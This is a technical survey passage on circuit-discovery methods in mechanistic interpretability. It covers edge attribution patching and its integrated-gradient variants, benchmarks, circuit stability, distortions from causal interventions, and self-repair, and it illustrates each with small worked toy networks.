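One backward pass gives the gradients for all edges. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients when a network is trained, works back from the output and finds the gradient of L with respect to each node's input. That input is a sum with one term per incoming edge, so a small change to any term has the same effect as an equal change to the sum. All edges into the same receiver therefore share one gradient. The whole procedure has four steps:

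1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store each node's output.
2. Do the same for the clean prompt.
3. Run a backward pass from L on the clean prompt and store the gradient at each node's input.
4. For each edge, multiply the change in the sender's output by the gradient at the receiver's input.

Step 4 uses only stored numbers. Syed and colleagues average the absolute value of each edge's score over many prompt pairs and keep the k highest-scoring edges as the circuit. They call the method edge attribution patching (EAP).

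### Estimates in the example network

On the clean input, the edge A→C carries 2, and C rises by 2 for each unit increase in that value. The estimated effect of corrupting the edge is (0 − 2) × 2 = −4, but the true effect is −3. The estimate is too large in magnitude because it applies the same slope all the way down to 0, while C reaches 0 when the edge carries 1/2 and can't fall any further.

We can also start from the corrupted run and estimate the effect of restoring the edge. In that run, the ReLU is off and the gradient is 0, so the estimate is (2 − 0) × 0 = 0, while the true effect is +3.

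| Edge | Corrupting it: estimate | Corrupting it: true effect | Restoring it: estimate | Restoring it: true effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x→A | −6 | −5 | +2 | +5 |
| x→D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A→C | −4 | −3 | 0 | +3 |
| A→Y | −2 | −2 | +2 | +2 |
| C→Y | −3 | −3 | +3 | +3 |

The estimates for the two edges into Y are exact because Y just adds its inputs. The errors come from the bend in C.

Averaging the gradient over the whole range removes the error for A→C. As the edge's value falls from 2 to 0, the gradient is 2 for the first three quarters of the range and 0 for the rest. Its average is 1.5, so the estimated change in f is −2 × 1.5 = −3. This works for any edge because integrating the gradient of f from e_clean to e_corr gives the total change in f.

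### Poor estimates that still find the circuit

Syed and colleagues tested EAP on three tasks for which other researchers had already found circuits. The first was Wang and colleagues' task with Mary and John. In the second, "Greater-Than", GPT-2 small has to complete a range of years with a later year. The third was completing Python docstrings, in a much smaller model with four layers and no MLPs. For every circuit size k, they counted how many of the top k edges were in the known circuit and how many were not. They summarised the results as an AUROC, which here is the probability that a random edge from the circuit ranks above a random edge from outside it. EAP had the highest AUROC on two of the tasks, and ACDC with the Kullback–Leibler divergence had the highest on the third.

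EAP approximates the interventions that ACDC carries out, but its estimates were not very accurate. On the docstring task, where the model is small enough to patch every edge, they had an R² of only 0.27 with the exact effects. The slope of the best-fitting line was 0.53, which Syed and colleagues interpret as EAP overestimating effects by about a factor of two. Noise in the estimates would also flatten the line, so the slope alone doesn't establish a consistent overestimate. Syed and colleagues did find clear overestimates among the outliers they examined, which were all edges from the initial token and position vectors.

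Estimates can rank edges well even when their values are inaccurate. Suppose four edges have exact effects of 5, 3, 0.1 and 0, and estimates of 2, 9, 0.2 and 0. The R² is about 0.22. But if the first two edges form the circuit, the AUROC is 1, because both have higher estimates than the other two, even though the estimates put them in the wrong order. Most edges in a real model have very little effect on any one task, so the estimates only have to be clearly larger for the few that matter. On Wang and colleagues' task, only six edges outside the known circuit had scores beyond ±0.25.

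The comparison also depends on the reference circuits, which people found by hand and which may contain mistakes, as Syed and colleagues acknowledge. If EAP ranks an edge highly but the reference circuit omits it, either one could be wrong.

They suggest using EAP to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest. On the docstring task, this recovered the circuit better than EAP alone.

### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

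Kramár and colleagues looked for cases where attribution patching misses something important. They consider false negatives more serious than false positives, because a researcher can patch the highest-scoring nodes exactly and discard any that turn out not to matter. This check would miss a node with a large effect but a tiny estimate. They experimented on nodes in Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, but both problems they found can affect edges too.

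The first problem is saturated attention. A head's attention weights come from a softmax, which becomes almost flat when one position receives nearly all the weight. If a head divides its attention between two positions and the first scores 8 higher than the second, the first gets a weight of 0.9997. If a corrupted key lowers the difference to −2, the weight falls to 0.12, a change of −0.88. The gradient at the clean value is 0.00034, so the linear estimate of the change is −0.0034, more than 250 times too small.

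To fix this, Kramár and colleagues compute the new attention weights exactly for each corrupted query or key, and use the gradient only for the effect of the weights on L. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes. This method greatly reduced the number of false negatives among attention nodes.

The second problem arises when a node's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose the output of the example network were Y = C − 2A. Corrupting A on the clean input would then change Y from −1 to 0, an effect of +1. But at the clean input, an extra unit of A lowers Y by 2 directly and raises it by 2 through C, so the gradient and the estimated effect are both 0. The estimates for the direct route and the route through C are +4 and −4, while the true effects are +4 and −3. The error in the second estimate is modest for that route, but it is as large as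 the total effect.

EAP scores the edges A→Y and A→C separately, so both would get large scores here. The edge x→A would still get 0 because it comes before the two routes split.

Kramár and colleagues' remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute estimates. Blocking the gradient through C gives A an estimate of +4. This is too large, but it would lead the researcher to check A with exact patching, which would show the true effect of +1. In their experiments, GradDrop found several neurons with large effects that would otherwise have been missed. It helped less when they averaged over many prompt pairs, because a cancellation on one pair often doesn't occur on another.

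Some false negatives may remain even with both fixes. To put an upper bound on their effects, Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of the low-scoring nodes. If subsets that contain a given node have about the same average effect as subsets that don't, the node's effect is probably small. This assumes that node effects are roughly additive.

### Averaging the gradient along a path

Integrated gradients, a method that researchers first used to score a network's inputs, averages the gradient over several points between two values. Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *SAGE*, write the version for an edge as

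effect ≈ (e_corr − e_clean) · (1/m) Σ_k ∂L(x_clean | do(E = e_k))/∂e, with e_k = e_clean + (k/m)(e_corr − e_clean)

where k runs from 1 to m. For one edge, this approaches the exact effect as m grows, as it did for A→C. But if we followed the formula literally, each edge would need m runs of its own, and exact patching needs only one.

Practical versions save time by changing many values at once. Hanna and colleagues' method, EAP-IG, blends the token vectors of the clean and corrupted prompts in m different proportions and runs the model on each blend. It averages the gradient at each node's input over these runs and multiplies the average by the change in the sender's output, as in EAP. They use m = 5, so the method takes about five times as long as EAP. On the example network, the five blends would have x = 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradient for A→C is 0 at x = 0.4 and 2 at the other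 four values, so the estimate is −3.2.

Because EAP-IG changes the whole input, it doesn't estimate the effect of do(E = e) for a single edge. For example, if the output is Y = A × C and corrupting A→Y lowers A by 2, the effect of corrupting that edge alone is −6, since Y still receives C = 3. EAP gives exactly −6 because the gradient with respect to A is 3. In EAP-IG, C shrinks along with A as the input moves towards the corrupted one. Over many blends of the two inputs, C averages 1.125, so the estimate is −2.25.

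EAP-IG can also use metrics that EAP can't, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original output. This divergence is never negative and equals 0 on the clean run, so its gradient there is zero and EAP would give every edge a score of 0. EAP-IG takes gradients on blended inputs, where they aren't zero.

Hanna and colleagues compared EAP, EAP-IG and exact patching on six tasks in GPT-2 small. They scored each edge, built circuits of various sizes from the scores, and corrupted every edge outside the circuit. They measured faithfulness as the share of the model's clean performance that remained, counting the fully corrupted run's performance as zero.

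EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on every task. When the model had to name the country of a given capital, EAP-IG's faithfulness was higher by at least 0.2 at all circuit sizes. In a task on subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits didn't work at all below 1,000 edges, partly because EAP scored the edge from the token vectors to the first MLP layer too low. On Wang and colleagues' task, with the logit difference as the metric, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while exact patching quickly passed 0.8.

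It isn't obvious why EAP-IG does better. Its scores correlated above 0.8 with the exact effects on every task, and EAP's correlation was always lower. But EAP-IG's errors weren't consistently smaller, and EAP's ranking of all edges was closer to the exact one. EAP-IG's ranking was better mainly among the top 50 or so edges. Those top edges probably matter more, since a circuit contains only a small fraction of the edges and a few of them can be essential.

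These results also weaken the case for judging a method by its overlap with a known circuit, as Syed and colleagues did. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP's circuits could share most of their nodes with the reference circuit and still fail to reproduce the behaviour. They saw something similar when they tested circuits on other tasks. The circuit for naming the country a capital belongs to and the circuit for naming an item's category (such as "gems" for "diamonds") had a node overlap of 0.58 (shared nodes divided by all nodes in either circuit). The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.2 on the category task. The category circuit was much larger, which may explain the difference.

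An alternative that takes less compute averages two gradients, one from the clean run and one from the corrupted run. For A→C, these are 2 and 0, so the estimate is −2. Venhoff and colleagues use this version, citing Hanna and colleagues' finding that it does about as well as EAP-IG when the two prompts differ only in small, specific ways.

### Benchmarks and networks with known circuits

*MIB* (2025) introduces the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a common test for comparing methods like these that measures faithfulness without a reference circuit. Researchers submit either several circuits of different sizes or a score for every component, from which the benchmark builds the circuits. The benchmark then measures the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, so a method does well if its small circuits already reproduce the behaviour. It keeps some test data private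 so that nobody can tune a method to it.

*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard et al., 2026) describes two scores based on this curve, using ten circuit sizes from 0.1% to 100% of the edges. The first is the area under the curve. The second is the area between the curve and 1, the faithfulness of the full model, so it also penalises circuits that do better than the full model. A circuit can do better if it leaves out components that work against the behaviour.

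A faithful circuit may still not be the one the model uses. To test this directly, we need a network whose circuit we already know. InterpBench is a collection of such networks, and it builds most of them in two stages. It first compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, so we know which components carry out each step. It then trains a second transformer to perform the same computation with the same components, but with weights more like those of an ordinarily trained network.

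Tan and colleagues reran ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG and two other methods on 16 networks of this kind, alongside two methods of their own. Their first method is a graph neural network (a network that takes a graph as input), trained on other models' known circuits to predict which edges belong to a circuit. Its median AUROC was 0.946. Their second method trains a small network separately for each model to choose which edges to keep, and its median AUROC was 0.950. They describe both as competitive with the existing methods and don't claim that either is the best.

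Even the largest of the 16 networks has only 1,520 edges, so success on them may not carry over to language models. Tan and colleagues also discarded 48 of the 84 InterpBench networks they considered because each had the same circuit as one of 8 others. An average over the full collection would therefore count a few circuits many times.

### How much the circuits vary

A circuit for a task comes from scores averaged over a sample of prompts, so a different sample might give a different circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured this variation in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. They first patched edges exactly in GPT-2 small, one prompt pair at a time, and found that the standard deviation of an edge's effect across pairs was often about half its mean. For EAP's estimates, it was often larger than the mean. Effects therefore vary considerably even without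 approximation, and the gradient estimates add more variation.

They then used EAP-IG to find circuits in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a newer language model from Meta, while changing the data in three ways. They compared pairs of circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of edges the two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. They also measured circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

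| Change to the data | Average Jaccard index | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling the same prompts with replacement | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New datasets for the same task | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Two circuits with 100 edges each have a Jaccard index of 0.56 if they share about 72 edges. Méloux and colleagues attribute the low figure for resampling to the limited number of prompts. New datasets also contain a limited number of prompts, so this doesn't fully explain why they gave more stable circuits. The last row isn't strictly comparable with the others because it leaves out one of the three tasks.

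The choice of settings mattered even more. On the Greater-Than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one version of EAP-IG found a circuit of 28 edges. Another version, which took the median score across prompts instead of the sum and used corrupted values instead of averages, found 10 edges. The two circuits shared only 3 edges but had almost the same error, 0.19 and 0.20. On Wang and colleagues' task, two methods found circuits of 6 and 9 edges that shared a single edge. Both circuits disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so neither explains the behaviour well, and their lack of overlap is weak evidence of how much two accurate circuits would differ.

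Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers repeat circuit discovery on at least 100 resampled datasets and report the average Jaccard index. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the average is above 0.8. They note that the index counts all edges equally, so a circuit with a stable core could still score badly if its least important edges keep changing.

Some of the variation across prompts probably reflects real differences in how the model handles them. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, divided addition problems into 64 groups by the number of digits in each operand, and scored all of the roughly 79,000 edges in Gemma-2-2B for each group. The edge rankings fell into about five clusters, which an average over all 64 groups would hide. Problems with a longer first number were in a different cluster from problems with a longer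 second number, although addition gives the same answer in either order. The model's accuracy also differed between the two orders, sometimes by more than 20 percentage points.

Filtering out unstable components can help. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that some of the most successful entries in a competition based on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark did this, and others combined the results of several methods.

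*Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoids corrupted prompts because the choice of corrupted prompt affects which circuit a researcher finds. The method computes gradients with respect to the model's weights on several paraphrases of each prompt, finds directions that the gradients share, and ranks attention heads and MLP weights by how much they contribute to those directions. The paper reports results comparable to or better than those of EAP and its variants on twelve tasks in two small models. However, the scores don't estimate the effect of an intervention, so finding out what do(E = e) would change still requires patching.

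### Interactions between edges

EAP and exact patching both give each edge a single number, which can't show how the edge's effect depends on other edges. Tan and colleagues define the interaction between two edges as

interaction = effect of corrupting both − effect of corrupting the first − effect of corrupting the second

In the example network, corrupting A→Y has an effect of −2, corrupting C→Y has an effect of −3 and corrupting both has an effect of −5, so the interaction is −5 + 2 + 3 = 0. If the output is instead Y = A × C, corrupting either edge alone has an effect of −6, as before, and so does corrupting both. The interaction is then −6 + 6 + 6 = +6.

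EAP gives the exact effect of each of these two edges, −2 × 3 = −6 for A→Y and −3 × 2 = −6 for C→Y. Their sum is still −12, twice the true joint effect, so a more accurate estimate for each edge can't solve this problem.

To capture the interaction, we need a second derivative, which measures how the gradient for one edge changes as the value on the other changes. Tan and colleagues show that, for two edges into the same node and small changes in their values, the interaction is approximately

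(change on the first edge) × (second derivative) × (change on the second edge)

For a product, the second derivative is 1, because the gradient for A→Y is C. The formula gives −2 × 1 × −3 = +6, which is exact even though the changes are large. The formula doesn't apply at sharp bends such as the one in ReLU, where the second derivative doesn't exist, but the definition in terms of corrupted runs still applies there.

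EAP-IG partly accounts for interactions because it changes both values together. For Y = A × C, it gives −2.25 for A→Y and −3 for C→Y. Their total, −5.25, is much closer to the joint effect of −6. But these scores don't show that corrupting either edge alone would lower Y by 6, or that the edges interact.

When edges are redundant, scoring them one at a time can produce a circuit that doesn't work. If Y = max(A, D), both edges into Y have an exact score of 0, so keeping only high-scoring edges would remove both, and Y would fall from 2 to 0. ACDC keeps one of them. Hanna and colleagues mention this kind of weakness, cautioning that circuits built from separate exact scores may be less accurate than ACDC's.

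Testing every pair of edges is infeasible for most models, since even GPT-2 small has about 528 million pairs. Tan and colleagues instead let their graph neural network combine information from connected edges before it scores each one. When they removed these connections and retrained the network, the median AUROC fell from 0.946 to 0.926. They note that interactions between edges may not be the only reason for this small drop.

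## When the intervention itself distorts the network

The do-operator leaves the network's equations unchanged, so L(x_clean | do(E = e)) is always the true output of the network under that intervention. But researchers usually want to use the result to explain what the network does on ordinary inputs, which requires the rest of the network to work as it normally does. It may work differently if a node receives a combination of inputs that never occurs in an ordinary run, or if later nodes compensate for the change.

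### Natural values in unnatural combinations

On the clean input, do(A→Y = 0) gives Y the values A = 0 and C = 3, which each occur in ordinary runs but never together. This doesn't matter in the example network, where Y simply adds its inputs. Suppose, however, that the output equation were

Y = A + C + ReLU(C − 2A)

For inputs of 0 or more, C is never greater than 2A, so the last term is 0 and this network has the same output as the original. If we set A→Y to 0 on the clean input, the last term becomes ReLU(3 − 0) = 3, and Y rises from 5 to 6. The same intervention lowers Y by 2 in the original network.

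The node intervention do(A = 0) has an effect of −5 in both networks. C falls to 0 along with A, so Y receives the same inputs as in the corrupted run. D is still 2, which never happens in an ordinary run with A = 0, but no node takes D as input.

Taking e from a real run ensures only that e itself is a natural value. Some other replacement values aren't natural even on their own. For example, the average of A over the two prompts is 1, but A isn't 1 on either prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda say that values from another prompt tend to push the model less far outside its normal range than ablation does.

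*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that using natural values for each entry is rarely enough to guarantee a natural activation vector. We can swap entries between any two members of a set of natural activation vectors without leaving the set only if the set contains every combination of the values that the individual entries take. A disc of radius 1 around the origin fails this test. It contains (1, 0) and (0, 1), but combining the first entry of (1, 0) with the second entry of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc.

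The same reasoning applies to the values a node receives along its edges. On the two prompts, Y receives (A, C) = (0, 0) or (2, 3). Corrupting one edge at a time produces (0, 3) and (2, 0), which neither prompt produces. In a transformer, the receiver gets only the sum of its senders' vectors, so an unusual combination matters only if the sum is unusual too. Closely matched prompts should help, since swapping one vector then changes the sum less.

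### Measuring the departure

Grant and colleagues measured how far three kinds of intervention move a language model's activations from their natural distribution. One adds the average difference between two conditions to an activation. Another replaces an activation with a sparse autoencoder's approximation of it. The third is a version of distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a change of coordinates for the activation vector so that swapping some of the new coordinates between two runs will change the output as a hypothesis predicts.

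Grant and colleagues compared natural and altered activations using the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance the points in one set must move to turn it into the other. For all three methods, this distance was greater than it was between two sets of natural activations. The researchers stress that this doesn't make the methods' conclusions wrong, because some departures from natural activations are harmless.

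Suppose an intervention changes a natural activation h to h + v. If the next weight matrix W maps v to zero, then W(h + v) = Wh, so the change is harmless to a claim about the next layer's output. The unusual value of D after do(A = 0) is harmless for this reason. A change can be harmful if it activates a part of the network that is inactive on natural activations. Grant and colleagues call such a part, like the term ReLU(C − 2A), a hidden pathway.

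A small classifier can show how a hidden pathway misleads a researcher. It has three hidden units and chooses class A if their activations sum to more than zero. Natural class A inputs activate either unit 1 or unit 2, and no natural input activates unit 3. Adding the average difference between the classes to a class B activation changes the answer to A, but for one of the two class B activations, only unit 3 becomes active. A researcher who checked only the output could wrongly conclude that the intervention had reproduced the normal mechanism for class A.

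One safeguard they suggest is to move the altered activation to the nearest weighted average of natural class A activations. In this example, unit 3 then stays inactive and the answer no longer changes to A. But a weighted average of natural activations may be unnatural too. Here it is the midpoint between the two class A activations, and the classifier doesn't assign that midpoint to class A. The failure to change the answer is therefore weak evidence about the original intervention.

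A hidden pathway can also have effects that the researcher's tests miss. Grant and colleagues add a third class and an input that represents context to the classifier. When this input is 0, the altered activation gives class A, as intended. When it is 0.8, natural activations keep their usual classes, but the altered activation gives the third class.

### Training interventions to stay closer to natural activations

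To reduce these departures, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to DAS's training objective. If a swap should produce an activation that represents "first name" and "plural", for example, they average natural activations that represent both and penalise the altered activation for differing from that average. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering accuracy, the share of swaps that gave the predicted answer.

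They also tested a version that applies the penalty only to the coordinates that DAS identifies as meaningful. The test used artificial activations with two meaningful dimensions, 16 dimensions of noise and ten classes. Training on the penalty alone gave a distance of 0.007, compared with 0.032 for ordinary DAS, and both methods were more than 99% accurate. The penalty also improved accuracy when they trained DAS on one group of classes and tested it on another.

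Across 30 training runs, differences in distance accounted for 73% of the variance in accuracy on the new classes. This doesn't establish that smaller departures caused the improvement, because the runs used three different training objectives, and the objective could have affected both distance and accuracy. Grant and colleagues also acknowledge that the penalty reduces harmless departures along with harmful ones, and that a small departure can still activate a hidden pathway.

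### Patching along a single direction

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had already identified a specific way in which DAS can activate a hidden pathway. They study interventions that overwrite an activation along one direction and leave the rest of the vector unchanged. If h is the original activation, s is the activation from the other run and v is a direction of length 1, the new activation is

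h + (v·s − v·h) v

Their simplest example is a network with hidden units h1 = x, h2 = 0 and h3 = x, and output y = 2h2 + h3, so y always equals x. The unit h1 is disconnected from the output, like D in the example network. The unit h2 is dormant, meaning that it doesn't vary across inputs but would affect the output if it did. Only h3 carries the input to the output. The table shows what happens when we run the network on x = 1 and patch in values from x = 5.

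| Direction patched | Hidden units after patching | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| h1 and h2 equally | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Patching h1 or h2 alone does not change the output, but patching along the direction halfway between them changes it as much as patching h3 does. The two runs differ along this direction because h1 differs, and the patch transfers part of that difference to h2, which affects the output. A researcher who looked only at the output might conclude that h1 and h2 together carry the input.

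Makelov and colleagues then looked for this effect in GPT-2 small, on Wang and colleagues' task with Mary and John. Heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on the position of the repeated name, which the name movers in later layers use. The layer 8 MLP lies between these two groups of heads but contributes little to the task. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction for the position signal among this MLP's neurons, and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They patched between prompts that differed only in the order of the first two names, and measured how much the logit difference fell. A fall of 100% would give both names the same logit.

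| What they patched | Fall in logit difference (%) | Predictions changed to the wrong name (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons in the MLP | −8 | 0.0 |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5 | 63.1 |

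The MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to a stream of 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its neuron activations have no effect on its output. Removing this disconnected part from the DAS direction eliminated most of the direction's effect. Patching all the neurons at once even made the model slightly more confident in the right name. In the residual stream, by contrast, all three patches had large effects. (No direction there is disconnected from every later component, so Makelov and colleagues removed the part that the name movers' queries ignore.)

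Makelov and colleagues call the direction in the MLP an interpretability illusion, and argue that many MLPs will contain one. If an MLP lies between two components that communicate through the residual stream, its neuron activations will usually contain a direction that correlates with the signal and another that could affect the output. DAS can combine the two whether or not the MLP takes part in the task. When they replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, they found a direction with an even stronger effect.

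This may also explain a puzzling result in fact editing. Meng and colleagues, who developed causal tracing, also introduced a way to change a fact by editing one MLP's weights. Later work found that these edits succeed even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues showed that, in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL, the edits are approximately equivalent to an intervention along one direction. Removing the direction's disconnected part almost entirely stopped this intervention from working, so a successful edit isn't good evidence that the layer stored the fact.

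### The dispute over "illusions"

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom had developed DAS, reject the term "illusion". They argue that natural activations generally vary along both connected and disconnected directions, so even a good explanation may involve a disconnected part.

They apply the removal test to h3, the direction in the three-unit network that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine. Removing its disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this remainder raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, a fifth of the full effect, so h3 appears to fail the test.

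The figure of one fifth depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. The patching formula requires a direction of length 1, and rescaling the remainder to that length gives the full output of 5. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the shortfall larger, but here it removes the shortfall. The test still fails, because the direction halfway between h1 and h2 has the same remainder after rescaling and also gives 5. The three-unit network has a single output, so removing everything disconnected leaves only one direction. The test can therefore distinguish directions in GPT-2's MLP, which writes to 768 dimensions, but not in this network.

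Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from GPT-2. They read the 4.2% of changed predictions as a failure to find anything, since the model gets about 92% of the prompts right. A percentage fall in the logit difference can look large even when the model's choice doesn't change. For example, if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about 50%. Makelov and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that several components usually share a task, so one that shifts the logit difference by half is important even if it rarely changes the answer alone.

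Makelov and colleagues trained each direction for factual recall on a single pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction only has to make the model return the other prompt's answer, and probably wouldn't work for other facts. This criticism doesn't apply to the experiment with names, where Makelov and colleagues tested the direction on new names and sentences.

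The two groups largely agree on the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search in GPT-2 small, they changed the model's choice in 70% of cases by patching the residual stream and in 4% by patching the MLP. The groups disagree about how to interpret an effect that appears only when one direction is patched. Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP might contain two real signals that normally cancel, and that they have no definition of a true explanation that would settle the question. They consider cancellation unlikely because the same argument would apply to many MLPs, and to MLPs with random weights. They also assume that heads and MLPs are meaningful units. In the three-unit network, rotating the hidden units can make the supposedly illusory direction the one that carries the input.

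The three-unit network also shows why the two sides can agree on the mathematics but disagree on the conclusion. Patching h3 gives (1, 0, 5), while patching along the direction between h1 and h2 gives (3, 2, 1). A natural run on x = 5 has (5, 0, 5), so both patches produce unnatural activations with the right output. Both are harmless if the claim is about which output the layer can produce. Only (3, 2, 1) misleads us about which units normally carry the input, because h2 is always 0 in an ordinary run. Grant and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the reply, likewise treat variation along a dormant direction as a departure from natural activations.

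The evidence favours Makelov and colleagues on the narrower question of what the MLP does on ordinary prompts. Patching all its neurons transfers every signal they carry, including any that cancel, but barely affects the answer. Makelov and colleagues recommend using DAS on the residual stream, through which all information at a position has to pass, and checking which components write to and read from the direction DAS finds.

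### When later layers compensate

Unnatural inputs can make a component seem more important than it is, while compensation by later layers, often called self-repair, can make it seem less important. For example, Wang and colleagues' backup heads take over when researchers remove the name mover heads. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour between whole layers in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family.

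They gave the model factual prompts, such as which sport an athlete plays, and measured each layer's effect on the logit of the model's top answer in two ways. For the direct effect, they converted the layer's output into logits using the model's final matrix. For the total effect, they replaced the layer's output with values from 15 other prompts and let the later layers recompute their outputs.

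For most prompts and layers, McGrath and colleagues found that replacing a layer's output had a larger direct effect than total effect. We might expect the total effect to be at least as large, because the replacement also disrupts later layers that use the output. In one example, they replaced the output of attention layer 18, and the direct effect of attention layer 20 increased. Many late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less. The model was not trained with randomly disabled components, so such training can't explain why later layers compensate.

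Adding one node to the example network reproduces this pattern. Let R = ReLU(D − A) and Y = A + C + R. On every ordinary input, D equals A, so R is 0 and Y is unchanged.

| Intervention on the clean input | A | C | R | Y | Change in Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| do(A = 0) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | −3 |
| do(A = 0), with R held at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| do(A = 0), with C held at 3 and R at 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | −2 |

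R partly compensates for the loss of A. If R were 2.5 times as large, do(A = 0) would leave Y at 5, and A would have no total effect. Holding every node between A and Y at its clean value prevents the compensation and gives the direct effect of −2. The edge intervention do(A→Y = 0) gives the same result, because R still receives A = 2 and stays at 0.

However, holding later nodes fixed again gives Y the unnatural combination of A = 0 and C = 3. This is a small problem when the receiver mostly adds its inputs, as the final logits do apart from the last rescaling, but an MLP layer in the middle of the network might respond unusually to it. It therefore helps to measure both effects and see which later nodes change when we don't hold them fixed.

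Self-repair usually reduces a total effect without eliminating it. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a figure from McGrath and colleagues that self-repair offsets about 70% of the effect, so removing a component that directly adds 10 to a logit would lower the logit by about 3. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda removed single attention heads and found self-repair in models of various families and sizes, using text from the full training distribution instead of a set of facts. The amount of self-repair varied greatly between prompts and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect, in which case removing a head that supports an answer makes the answer more likely.

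Some of this compensation comes from the last rescaling before the logits, which enlarges the remaining contributions if removing a head makes the final residual stream smaller. Rushing and Nanda also trace part of the effect to small sets of neurons that normally counteract the head's output and do so less when the head is removed.

Layers also counteract each other in this way when nobody intervenes. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded what each layer added to the residual stream for about 100,000 tokens of text. They compared these additions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In five of the seven model families they studied, the average similarity between neighbouring layers was about −0.2, so each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous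 one had added. In OLMo 7B, the pattern was absent after 5% of training and had begun to appear by 21%.

Patrawala and colleagues also changed the size of a layer's contribution and found that the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. Such correction would make a total effect smaller than a direct effect even if no backup component became active. For example, if a layer adds 10 in some direction and the next layer normally removes 3 of it, deleting the first layer's contribution also eliminates the correction, so the stream changes by only 7.

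This can't explain all self-repair. Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 small, but GPT-2 is one of the two model families in which Patrawala and colleagues did not find the pattern. In McGrath and colleagues' example, the compensating attention layer was two layers after the one they altered, and Patrawala and colleagues found no average opposition between layers that far apart.
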